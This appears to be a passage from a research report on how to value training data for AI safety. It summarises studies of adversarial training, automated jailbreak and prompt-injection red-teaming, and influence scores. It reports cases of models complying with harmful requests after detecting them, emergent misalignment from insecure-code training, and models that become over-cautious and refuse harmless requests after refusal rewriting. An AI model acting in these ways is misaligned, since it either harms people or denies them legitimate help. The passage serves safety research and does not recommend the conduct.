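|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20.8% → 11.9% | 60.4% → 59.9% |
| 4B | 26.2% → 9.4% | 69.0% → 73.7% |
| 8B | 12.6% → 6.7% | 77.8% → 78.0% |

These figures are averages across fine-tuning on safety data, general data and a mixture of the two. The safety gain is still large, but only one of the three models clearly improves in general ability.

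When all the mid-training prompts were unsafe, the 4B model's attack success rate fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. The best balance came when about a quarter of the prompts were unsafe.

Another experiment trained the 4B model on the same reasoning examples and varied only the training stage. Using them for fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 22.8%, the same as standard fine-tuning, while using them for mid-training reduced it to 7.5%. A developer who valued these examples by fine-tuning on them would have concluded that they did nothing for safety.

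### When to measure the value

Timing within pretraining can matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested adding rephrased text and refusals from the beginning, after 20% or after 60% of a 600-billion-token run. With ordinary text generation, measured straight after pretraining, the models were safest if the additions started at 20% or 60%, and least safe if they had trained only on safe text throughout. With the search method that avoids warning markers, starting at the beginning worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results.

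A value calculated at the end of pretraining can therefore have the wrong sign. If the utility is low toxicity, the 4chan text's marginal contribution to Li and colleagues' clean corpus is −8.1 points when they test the base model and +11.4 points when they test it after DPO. Both numbers are correct for the utility they measure, but only the second is useful to a developer who plans to use DPO. In-Run Data Shapley has the same limitation when a developer applies it only to pretraining.

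One solution is to include the later training stages in the utility function. For each subset of the pretraining data, the developer would pretrain a model, apply the planned fine-tuning and then test its safety. This adds a fine-tuning run to every pretraining run, and the resulting values would hold only for that fine-tuning method. To value text such as the hazardous biology, a developer who intends to release a model's weights would also need to test each model after the kinds of fine-tuning an attacker might try.

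## Adversarial prompts and their changing worth

Like refusal examples, adversarial data can lower a model's score on an ordinary test. It helps only when somebody attacks the model, and how much it helps changes as developers fix weaknesses and attackers find new ones.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers long before chat models. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters each training image to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered image with its correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack.

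In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how much data this defence needs. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 91% clean accuracy without adversarial training. The table gives averages over 30 adversarially trained models. "By loss" means they removed equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
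|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 44.6% |
| 20% removed at random | 73.3% | 39.6% |
| 20% removed by loss | 70.7% | 37.8% |
| 60% removed at random | 64.0% | 33.5% |
| 60% removed by loss | 50.6% | 25.3% |

Replacing ordinary images with altered ones therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. Networks without adversarial training usually score close to zero against strong attacks, so the gain in robust accuracy was probably about 45 points. If attackers have altered a share q of the test images, the net gain in accuracy is 44.6q − 11.3(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 20%. A developer who tested on typical traffic would conclude that adversarial training makes the classifier worse.

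Kaufmann and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why clean and robust accuracy conflict. Each example has one robust feature, which a small alteration can't reverse but which sometimes points to the wrong class. It also has many fragile features, which are nearly useless individually but very reliable together. A classifier that averages the fragile features is right more than 99% of the time on clean data, but less than 1% of the time when an attacker shifts them all slightly. If the robust feature is right 90% of the time, a classifier that relies on it alone scores 90% with or without an attack. Data that moves a model from the fragile features to the robust one therefore lowers its clean accuracy by about 10 points and raises its robust accuracy by about 90.

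The choice of measure also affects which images seem worth keeping. On CIFAR-10, removing only the highest-loss images mainly hurt clean accuracy, while robust accuracy was slightly lower than after random removal. On handwritten digits, the two measures ranked the pruned datasets in opposite orders. Removing 60% of the images at random left 98.0% clean and 65.5% robust accuracy, while removing 60% by loss left 94.6% and 70.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues report that pruning by loss made the digit models more robust than training on all the images, but the difference was 0.06 points and individual runs varied by more than 7 points.

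### Choosing 700 examples out of 40,000

For chat models, the attack success rate replaces robust accuracy, and lower is better. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied this rate in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations, at each point in the text, whether the model would refuse. In poorly protected models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the thinking and then fell sharply just before the answer, so these models seemed to detect harmful requests but comply anyway.

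Yin and colleagues used the size of this fall to select training data. They scored each example by its highest refusal probability during the thinking minus the probability at the end. From about 40,000 safety examples, a mix of plain and disguised harmful requests, they kept the 700 with the highest scores. They compared this selection with two others, one made by another model that picked out unsafe cases (5,616 examples) and one made by keyword rules (21,566). The table shows their results averaged over two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attack results are also averaged over two tests.

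| Selection method | Examples | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 30.1% | 44.1% |
| Largest fall in refusal probability | 700 | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Model judge | 5,616 | 3.5% | 42.3% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 2.8% | 42.1% |
| Everything | about 40,000 | 1.6% | 41.8% |

Yin and colleagues call the safety of the 700 comparable to that of the full set. This is a little generous, since about three times as many attacks succeeded with the 700. But the 700 examples achieved 88% of the full set's reduction in successful attacks and lowered the MMLU-Pro score by less than half as much. Judged on MMLU-Pro alone, all four datasets have a negative value and the largest looks worst. Similarly, a valuation based on helpfulness would have given Llama 2's safety data no credit.

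### The average example and the best one

Training on all 40,000 examples reduced the attack success rate by 28.4 points, or about 0.0007 points per example. Training on only the selected 700 reduced it by 25 points, or 0.036 per example, 50 times as much. Adding the other 39,300 reduced it by a further 3.4 points, less than 0.0001 per example. So the average value of an example in a large adversarial dataset can be tiny even if a small part of the dataset accounts for most of the reduction in attacks' success.

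The 700 look more valuable in these figures because they were counted first, as with the interchangeable refusal sets earlier. The figures don't include a comparison with 700 examples drawn at random. Random examples might have done nearly as well, since Bianchi and colleagues succeeded with a similar number and no such selection. In that case a developer could buy any 700 and stop. If random examples did much worse, a few examples would be worth far more than the average. A flat price per example would then underpay their suppliers, and it would be worth paying somebody to find such examples.

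The selection also depends on the model, because the scores come from the model's own activations. A different model could select a different 700 examples. The same model would presumably give these examples low scores after training on them, because it would no longer abandon its refusals at the last moment.

### Attacks collected against the current model

Some training methods take this into account by looking for new attacks after each update. In *MART* (2023), an early example, one model wrote attacks and another learned to resist them over several rounds. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 84.7% when measured by a reward model but by 53.7% when measured by human evaluators, so the attack data appeared considerably more valuable under automatic scoring.

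Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, run up to three automated attack methods against the current model in each round. They keep only prompts that get a fully harmful answer, so a prompt that the model already resists is discarded, however well it worked on an earlier version. Short trials then train copies of the model on 512 successful attacks from each source and measure the gain on held-out requests:

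gain = attack success rate before training − attack success rate after training

This is a marginal contribution to the current model, with utility measured by attack success. The most promising sources go on to full training. ReSI accepts an update only if the gain is positive and the model scores no more than three points below the original model on answering harmless requests and following instructions. The accepted model becomes the target of the next round.

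The table compares four models before the first and after the last accepted round. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests similar to those in the training data. X-Teaming adapts its attack over several turns of conversation, and Zheng and colleagues did not use it in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak attack success | X-Teaming attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
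| Qwen3.6 27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 85.7% → 84.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 73.4% → 70.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 87.2% → 86.3% |
| Safin-1 35B | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 77.1% → 79.4% |

The adversarial examples helped against a kind of attack they did not include, so a test limited to familiar attacks would miss part of their value. General knowledge fell slightly in three of the four models, so a valuation based on it would usually have been negative.

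These results are weaker evidence that the attacks need to be fresh. Safin-1 improved a lot in a single round that used prompts from the existing WildJailbreak collection. ReSI also searches over training methods and data mixtures, which could account for some of the gains. A direct test would compare training on new attacks with more training on the old ones, starting from the same first-round model.

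Zheng and colleagues report attack success at the start and end of the process but not after every round. *CHASE* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender in turn, reports results for each round, but it measures how harmful the answers were rather than how many attacks succeeded. The average harm score on five held-out attacks fell from about 0.48 to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 over three rounds, and each drop after the first was roughly half the size of the one before.

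### When developers have fixed a weakness

Successful attacks can become so scarce that almost nothing is left to train on. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the pool of successful attacks on a Qwen model shrank from 5,784, covering 99 harmful behaviours, to 11, covering 9. One checkpoint in the same study resisted all 227,944 attempts on the training behaviours, so the researchers did not train it further. More attacks of the same kind on those behaviours would have had almost no value for that checkpoint.

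A value near zero may also mean that the test has become too easy. When fewer than 5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed, ReSI therefore measures the gain on 50 requests that use a harder kind of attack. In a later round for Qwen, Zheng and colleagues compared three sources of attack data. After short trials, 0, 0 and 1 of 128 WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, a difference too small to rank the sources. On the harder test, 8 of 50 attacks succeeded after training on the best source and 15 of 50 after training on either of the others, though the ranking is uncertain with only 50 requests.

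ReSI stopped on all four models because no further update passed its checks. The available attack data then had no more usable value under ReSI's rules, but the models were still easy to attack in other ways. X-Teaming attacks still succeeded between 17% and 43% of the time.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found a similar gap at OpenAI. They tested GPT-5.6 on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The model resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 competition. When an automated attacker wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, slightly under 4% succeeded. So GPT-5.6 had little left to learn about these scenarios from the old collection, but could still learn from new attacks.

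### When a new attack appears

The value of a dataset for resisting attacks can be written as

value = Σ over attack types a of q(a) × (s(a) − s′(a))

where q(a) is the share of test attacks of type a, s(a) is how often they succeed without the dataset, and s′(a) is how often they succeed with it. Both q and s can change while the dataset stays the same.

Suppose a supplier offers 500 examples of an unusual attack in January. The developer's test doesn't include that attack, and training on the examples doesn't change the results for the attacks it does include, so their value is zero. In March, attackers start using the unusual attack, and the developer makes it 20% of the test. It succeeds 90% of the time, and training on the 500 examples would reduce this to 10%. Their value is now 0.2 × 80 = 16 percentage points. If a second supplier then offers 500 similar examples that reduce the rate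 from 10% to 8%, those are worth 0.4 points. A developer who had deleted the first set in January for scoring zero would have to collect it again while the attacks were succeeding.

Even a few examples of a new attack can be very useful. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes a defence that generates many variations of the few attacks seen so far and trains a safety filter on them. The defence substantially reduced the success of those attacks and of others that differed from them, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The first report of a new attack may therefore be worth much more than the thousandth, which is a good reason for companies to reward people who find model failures.

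The same pattern recurred during the training of GPT-Red, the automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained attackers and defenders together, and attack success fell whenever a defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. They argue that models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks because the collections are too small. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of attack data collected in advance.

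Producing a steady supply of new attacks can take a lot of computation, though. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacks may also be less valuable to other developers. In an early experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

### Keeping old examples

Old attack data can become useful again because later training may weaken a model's defences. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a follow-up to ReSI from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, collects new attacks for each version of its model partly to catch weaknesses that earlier updates introduced. ReSI can mix examples from earlier safety training into later rounds. These made up 1,680 of the 8,400 examples in DeepSeek's third round and 484 of the 1,088 in Ministral's second.

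Zheng and colleagues did not repeat those rounds without the old examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped. But their value to a model that has already learned from them is a poor guide to whether a developer should keep them, because the developer's next model may start from a new pretraining run without the earlier fixes. The old attacks could then work again.

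## Influence scores aimed at refusal and harm

Most of the values in the last few sections came from retraining a model with and without some of its data. Influence scores need no retraining, so a developer can use relatively little compute to score the same data several times, once for maths, once for refusing and once for harmful answers. These separate scores could give safety data proper credit if they correctly predict how the data affects the model. The scores do find relevant examples, but it is much less clear that adding or deleting high-scoring examples changes the model as predicted.

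### The target set decides the score

With the sign chosen so that helpful examples score above zero, the influence formula from earlier becomes an inner product:

score(z) = v · ∇L(z), where v = H⁻¹ ∇L(target)

Here L(target) is the average loss on the target set. The vector v does not depend on z, so choosing another target set can change every score even if the training data and model stay the same. Many practical methods leave out H⁻¹ and compare the example's gradient with the target set's. Some use the inner product, and others use cosine similarity, which divides by the gradients' lengths so that an example can't score highly just because its gradient is large.

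Suppose a model has two parameters, where the first mostly affects maths and the second mostly affects refusal. A refusal example has the gradient (0.02, 0.90) and a maths example has (0.90, 0.02).

| Target set | v | Refusal example | Maths example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | (1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Good answers to alarming but safe requests | (0.1, −0.6) | −0.54 | 0.08 |
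| 99% maths, 1% refusals | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.03 | 0.89 |

The refusal example is nearly worthless, very valuable or harmful, depending on the row. In the last row, which resembles an ordinary benchmark suite with a little safety mixed in, the refusal example gets about a thirtieth of the maths example's score.

### Harmless words in harmful text

A target set can also consist of harmful responses. A high score then means that the training example pushes the model towards similar responses. Developers usually look for unsafe training data with moderation classifiers, but Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that these classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognise only predefined categories of harm. An attribution method needs only a small set of unsafe examples, which a developer can replace when a new concern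 arises.

Most words in a harmful text are harmless, which makes attribution difficult. A revised version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, distinguishes the tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral ones that any fluent text needs, such as function words and innocent facts. An example's gradient sums the contributions of all its tokens, so the neutral ones can easily dominate.

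In a simplified case, an unsafe answer's gradient has a component of 1 in a direction associated with harm and 4 in a direction associated with ordinary prose. A harmless answer's components are 0 and 4. If an unsafe target has the same components as the unsafe answer, its cosine similarity is 1 with that answer and 0.97 with the harmless one, so a small difference in topic or style could reverse their order. If the prose component shrinks to a tenth of its size in every text, the harmless answer's similarity falls to 0.37 while the unsafe answer's stays at 1. The revised method does something similar to both the training examples and the targets, and it improved detection of jailbreak data and gender bias.

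### Refusals mistaken for unsafe data

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tested how well such scores find unsafe examples. The researchers hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked everything by similarity to 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 safe responses, many of them refusals, to harmful or harmful-sounding prompts.

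The table shows how well each method ranked unsafe examples above the others, averaged over three unsafe datasets. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one. The first four methods used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the last two are moderation classifiers. LESS is gradient similarity adjusted for the Adam optimiser.

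| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Adding the refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but the similarity methods ranked many refusals among the most unsafe examples. One of the added refusals repeats most of the wording of a request about oppressing women before condemning the idea, so it has a lot in common with a harmful answer on the same subject.

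A developer who deleted the top of such a ranking would therefore remove refusals along with the unsafe data. Unlike ordinary noise, this error affects safety data in particular, and it is direct evidence that an estimate can undervalue refusal examples even when the developer has chosen a sensible target. But the evidence covers only targets made of harmful responses, and a target set of good refusals might rank the same examples correctly.

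The results also depended heavily on the choice of target answers. Jiao and colleagues normally used the responses that came with the unsafe datasets. When they instead used unsafe responses from the trained model itself, a one-billion-parameter model, LESS's score on one dataset fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.002. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. A developer trying to trace a chatbot's harmful answer to its training data would probably use that answer as the target, and might fail to find the data responsible.

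### Retraining without the flagged examples

For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and retrained the models. They did this only in the version without added refusals. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each row uses a different source of unsafe data and test prompts.

| Source | All data | 30 removed by LESS | 30 removed by Wildguard | No unsafe data |
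|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| XSTest-response | 86.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 56.0% |

Removing the examples that LESS flagged lowered the attack success rate in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three sources, and always gave a lower rate than the other three methods. Wildguard was better at recognising unsafe examples, but removing the ones it flagged lowered the rate by a smaller amount. This may be because a classifier measures how bad a text is, while a gradient also reflects how much the model would learn from it.

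The numbers are noisy, however. On ToxicChat, the model was safer after removing 30 training examples than after training with no unsafe data, even though at least 67 unsafe examples remained. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 10 or 30 prompts, answered five times each, so differences of a few points mean little. The retraining also left out the refusals, so it doesn't show what happens when a method flags refusals and the developer deletes them.

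### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Some training data makes a model less safe even though a moderation classifier wouldn't flag it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) first studied a known case, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples with the gradients of the misaligned models' harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%.

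They then applied the method to the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. To reduce computation, they left out the Hessian and used gradients from only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. Processing all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs. They used 43,469 unsafe responses from a public dataset as the target set and removed the 20% of Tülu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the target set.

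For comparison, they had a language model grade how unsafe each example was from 0 to 5, then removed the 20% graded most unsafe. The table shows how often an attack succeeded against models trained on each version of the data. The attack searches for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
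| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also gave the lowest success rate for an attack spread over several conversation turns. The abstract's "up to 22%" is a relative reduction, equal to about 11 percentage points for Qwen. Scores for maths, coding, medicine and following instructions usually stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

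So nearly 188,000 examples together had a value of about zero on ordinary benchmarks but a clearly negative value for safety. A valuation that ignores safety therefore undervalues refusal examples and also fails to penalize data that counteracts them. If the filter also removed some of Tülu 3's refusals, as the *DATE-LM* results suggest it might, removing the other examples improved safety more than losing those refusals reduced it.

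It is less clear why the removed examples were harmful. They included a disproportionate number of maths solutions with failed program runs, word problems worked through in prose, and simple requests to write a function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks might teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them by removing each kind of example separately. They also tried only one target set. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) supports the general finding with a different technique, which uses a model's internal activations to find ordinary-looking examples that weaken safety.

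### Deleting and doubling influential examples

If influence scores measure what an example contributes, deleting the highest-scoring examples should weaken the target behaviour, and giving them more weight should strengthen it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (two versions of OLMo 2 and one each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3).

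Their main test concerned abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as "When will AI take over the world?" They scored 64,000 examples from a Tülu 3 mix against 300 target questions paired with suitable abstentions. They then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples (2.5% of the data), which should encourage abstention, the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it, and random groups of the same size.

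For each group, they retrained the model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order, after deleting the group or doubling its weight. The effects were small and inconsistent. Neither change reliably beat the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Using other weights did not produce a steady pattern, nor did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600.

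One reason may be redundancy. Deleting 1,600 examples leaves 62,400, and some of those probably have much the same effect as the deleted ones, as with the interchangeable refusal sets. The formula also estimates the effect of a very small change in one example's weight, whereas deleting 1,600 examples at once is a large change that can alter the whole training run.

### Rewriting their responses

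Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in each group and replaced the responses with abstentions. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
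| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples raised the rate by between 7 and 21 points, while rewriting random ones raised it by at most 5.5, so adding 1,600 abstentions to the training set does not by itself explain the increase. The effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The models also became somewhat too cautious. For the larger OLMo model, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples lowered the share of abstentions that were justified from 77% to 68%.

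The inner product helps explain why rewriting can work when deletion doesn't. Suppose an example scores −0.1 with its original response and would score +1 with an abstention. Deleting it improves the predicted result by 0.1, while rewriting it improves the result by 1.1. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, the lowest scores rose the most and changed from negative to positive.

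Many of the selected examples also contained questions that are hard or impossible to answer. One of the lowest-scoring examples paired a question about whether two obscure pieces of music were alike with a confident reply. The influence scores had singled out a question on which the model could learn to abstain, even though the original response taught it to answer.

### Refusal and over-refusal

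Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they used refusals as the target, although they tried this only on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The target set was 300 harmful prompts with refusals. The first three tests in the table measure resistance to harmful requests, many of them disguised, and they use XSTest to check for over-refusal. Higher is better in every column.

| Change to 1,600 examples | WildJailbreak (harmful) | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest |
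|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Highest-scoring doubled | 77.9 | 66.0 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Lowest-scoring deleted | 78.4 | 67.7 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Random rewritten as refusals | 79.5 | 67.3 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Lowest-scoring rewritten as refusals | 83.1 | 70.0 | 83.8 | 36.8 |
| Highest-scoring rewritten as refusals | 88.0 | 75.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |

Doubling the highest-scoring examples made the model slightly less safe on these three tests, and so did deleting the lowest-scoring ones, though both changes should have made it safer. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples improved the results on all three tests, while attaching the same refusals to random requests had almost no effect. Rewriting responses in the opposite direction substantially weakened refusal.

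The improvement came with a fall in the XSTest score from 51.6 to 25.2. Luo and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal and attribute it to the broad target set, which mixed many kinds of harm. Their procedure also gave every selected request a stock refusal, whether or not refusal was warranted, which seems another likely cause.

Over-refusal probably did increase, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The XSTest score fell just as far after the highest-scoring examples were rewritten to encourage compliance, which shouldn't happen if XSTest measured only over-refusal. On another set of harmless prompts, the score rose from 64.4 to 76.4 after the refusals were added.

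### When deletion works

Deletion has worked better when the unwanted behaviour came from the data that researchers were searching. *Probe based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a model that had learned during direct preference optimisation to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used a simple classifier on the model's activations to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing them reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping which response in each pair was marked as better reduced it by 78%. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise used deletion to reduce misalignment in models trained on narrow datasets such as bad medical advice.

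In these cases, a particular set of examples introduced a new fault that little else in the data taught. By contrast, a model can learn to abstain and refuse from many parts of a large mix, so losing any one part may matter less. *Follow the Gradient* had to remove a fifth of Tülu 3 to get its result, eight times the share that Luo and colleagues changed. The target matters as well as the amount, since *Follow the Gradient* looked for data resembling harmful answers rather than data that encouraged refusals.

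### Paying by influence score

A buyer who paid suppliers in proportion to influence scores would first have to choose a target set, and that choice could decide who got paid. If the buyer used one target for maths and another for safety, they would still have to decide how to weight the two scores.

Another problem is that the scores in Luo and colleagues' results did not predict what the buyer would gain or lose. The buyer would pay the most for 1,600 examples that it could delete without reliably changing a model's behaviour. It would pay nothing for the lowest-scoring examples, or even charge to take them, although in three of the four models these were the best examples to rewrite as abstentions. Much of the potential value of these examples lay in their questions, and the rest would come from whoever wrote the better responses. A score for the original question and response does not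 measure either contribution.

Scores also depend on the buyer's model. The two OLMo models shared only 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring ones, though both figures are well above the 2.5% expected by chance. Between 12% and 15% of Gemma's lowest-scoring examples were among the highest-scoring for each of the other models, so a supplier could earn a bonus from one buyer and a penalty from another for the same example. Scores from the smallest model were still useful for choosing which examples to rewrite for the others, so they are more promising for finding data to improve than for setting prices.

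### Methods that disagree

Two buyers with the same model and target set could still pay different amounts if they used different attribution methods. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that draw on four kinds of information: gradients, a model's internal activations, the output of separate text-embedding models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random training examples for each combination of model and dataset.

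Rankings based on different kinds of information had little in common, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Rankings from simple gradient similarity and from the version that includes the Hessian also had little in common, although both methods start from the same gradients. The pattern was fairly stable across models and datasets, so it is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

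Schoenegger and Roth found more agreement when they tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods using the same kind of information. Even this may overstate the agreement, because they fitted a separate prediction rule for each test case, and a rule could reverse the first method's ranking if that predicted the second method's ranking better. Two methods could therefore count as agreeing even if one ranked an example at the top and the other ranked it at the bottom.

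Their inspection of individual cases also suggests how these methods might credit the wrong examples for refusals. Some methods grouped refusals with examples about missing information or a model's knowledge cutoff, even when the subjects were unrelated. All these responses state what the model can't or won't do, so a statement about a cutoff date could receive some of the credit for refusing a dangerous request.

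Schoenegger and Roth warn that somebody acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset's influence. A buyer whose payments depend on the result would have a reason to do this. Fixing the method, model and target set in the contract would prevent the buyer from switching later, but the supplier would still need to know before signing how that combination treats refusals.

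## Preference datasets scored by different reward models

Shapley values depend on the utility function, just as influence scores depend on the target set. For a chat model, this function is often the average score from a reward model, so the choice of reward model can change each dataset's value. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, calculated Shapley values for nine sources of preference data under three reward models.

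All nine sources are parts of UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several rated responses each. For every prompt, the researchers paired the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one. ShareGPT and UltraChat are chatbot conversations, Evol-Instruct contains complex instructions, and four sources come from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. The last two, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, are the closest to safety data. TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and FalseQA has questions with a false premise, such as why the moon is hotter than the sun.

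### Nine models instead of 511

Nine sources have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, including the empty combination, which is the base model. Exact Shapley values would normally require a training run for each of the other 511.

Tamine and colleagues reduce this to nine runs by changing how a model learns from several sources. DPO and similar methods compare the model in training with a fixed reference model and reward it for increasing the likelihood of the preferred response, relative to the reference, more than that of the rejected one. Developers usually pool all the data and use the base model as the reference throughout. In sequential training, the model learns from one source at a time, and the model produced by each stage becomes the starting point and reference for the next.

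Suppose that every stage reaches the exact optimum. Training on a source then multiplies the odds between any two responses to a prompt by a factor that depends on the source but not on the reference model. The order of the sources therefore makes no difference, and nine models, each trained on one source, provide all the factors. For a combination S, the score of response y to prompt x is

score(x, y) = log π₀(y | x) + Σ over i in S of ( log πᵢ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) )

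Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and πᵢ(y | x) is that probability for the model trained only on source i. The score equals the log-probability under the sequentially trained model plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt, so it can rank the responses correctly.

For example, suppose the base model favours response A over response B by 2 to 1. Training on one source alone changes the odds to 6 to 1, a factor of 3, and training on a second source alone changes them to 1 to 1, a factor of ½. The formula predicts odds of 2 × 3 × ½ = 3 to 1 after training on both.

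### From scores to utilities

The formula scores complete responses but can't generate new ones efficiently, because finding the probability of the next word would require summing the scores of every possible continuation. Tamine and colleagues instead had the base model write 16 responses, of up to 64 tokens each, to each of 512 held-out prompts. For every combination of sources, they picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and had a reward model rate it. The average rating is the combination's utility.

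The log-probabilities add up across sources, but the utilities do not, because utility depends only on the top response. If ShareGPT and UltraChat would each move the same good response to the top, adding the second does not change the utility, and the two share the credit, like the interchangeable refusal sets earlier.

This design would be a problem for valuing refusal data. A combination can only select from responses the base model already writes. If none of the 16 responses to a harmful request is a refusal, the design cannot credit any source for teaching the model to refuse that request.

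### How well the approximation held

Real training does not reach the exact optimum, so the researchers checked the formula against models they had trained in sequence. They used four small base models, three combinations (of three, six and nine sources) and three orders for each combination. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses on 512 preference pairs. The formula's gaps differed from the trained models' gaps by less than twice the difference between repeat runs with different random seeds.

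They also compared sequential training with ordinary pooled training on the smallest model, which has 135 million parameters. The difference was 1.2 to 1.4 times the variation between seeds. The two procedures led to different choices of the better response on 1.3% of the pairs when there were three sources and 3.0% when there were nine.

These results support the approximation, but they test only the gaps for three combinations, not the Shapley values themselves. Variation between seeds is also a lenient standard, since it was enough to scramble Wang and Jia's rankings of single images. A whole source should have a larger and steadier effect than one image, but an error of this size could still change the sign of a value close to zero.

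### Values under three reward models

The three reward models, versions of Skywork-Reward, GRM and UltraRM, were all general-purpose. Their scales differ, so Tamine and colleagues converted each model's ratings to standard deviations. In their plots of the resulting values, ShareGPT and UltraChat stand apart from the other sources, and most of the FLAN sources lie near zero. The paper gives no numbers for TruthfulQA or FalseQA, so the results do not show whether the method gives truthfulness data a low value.

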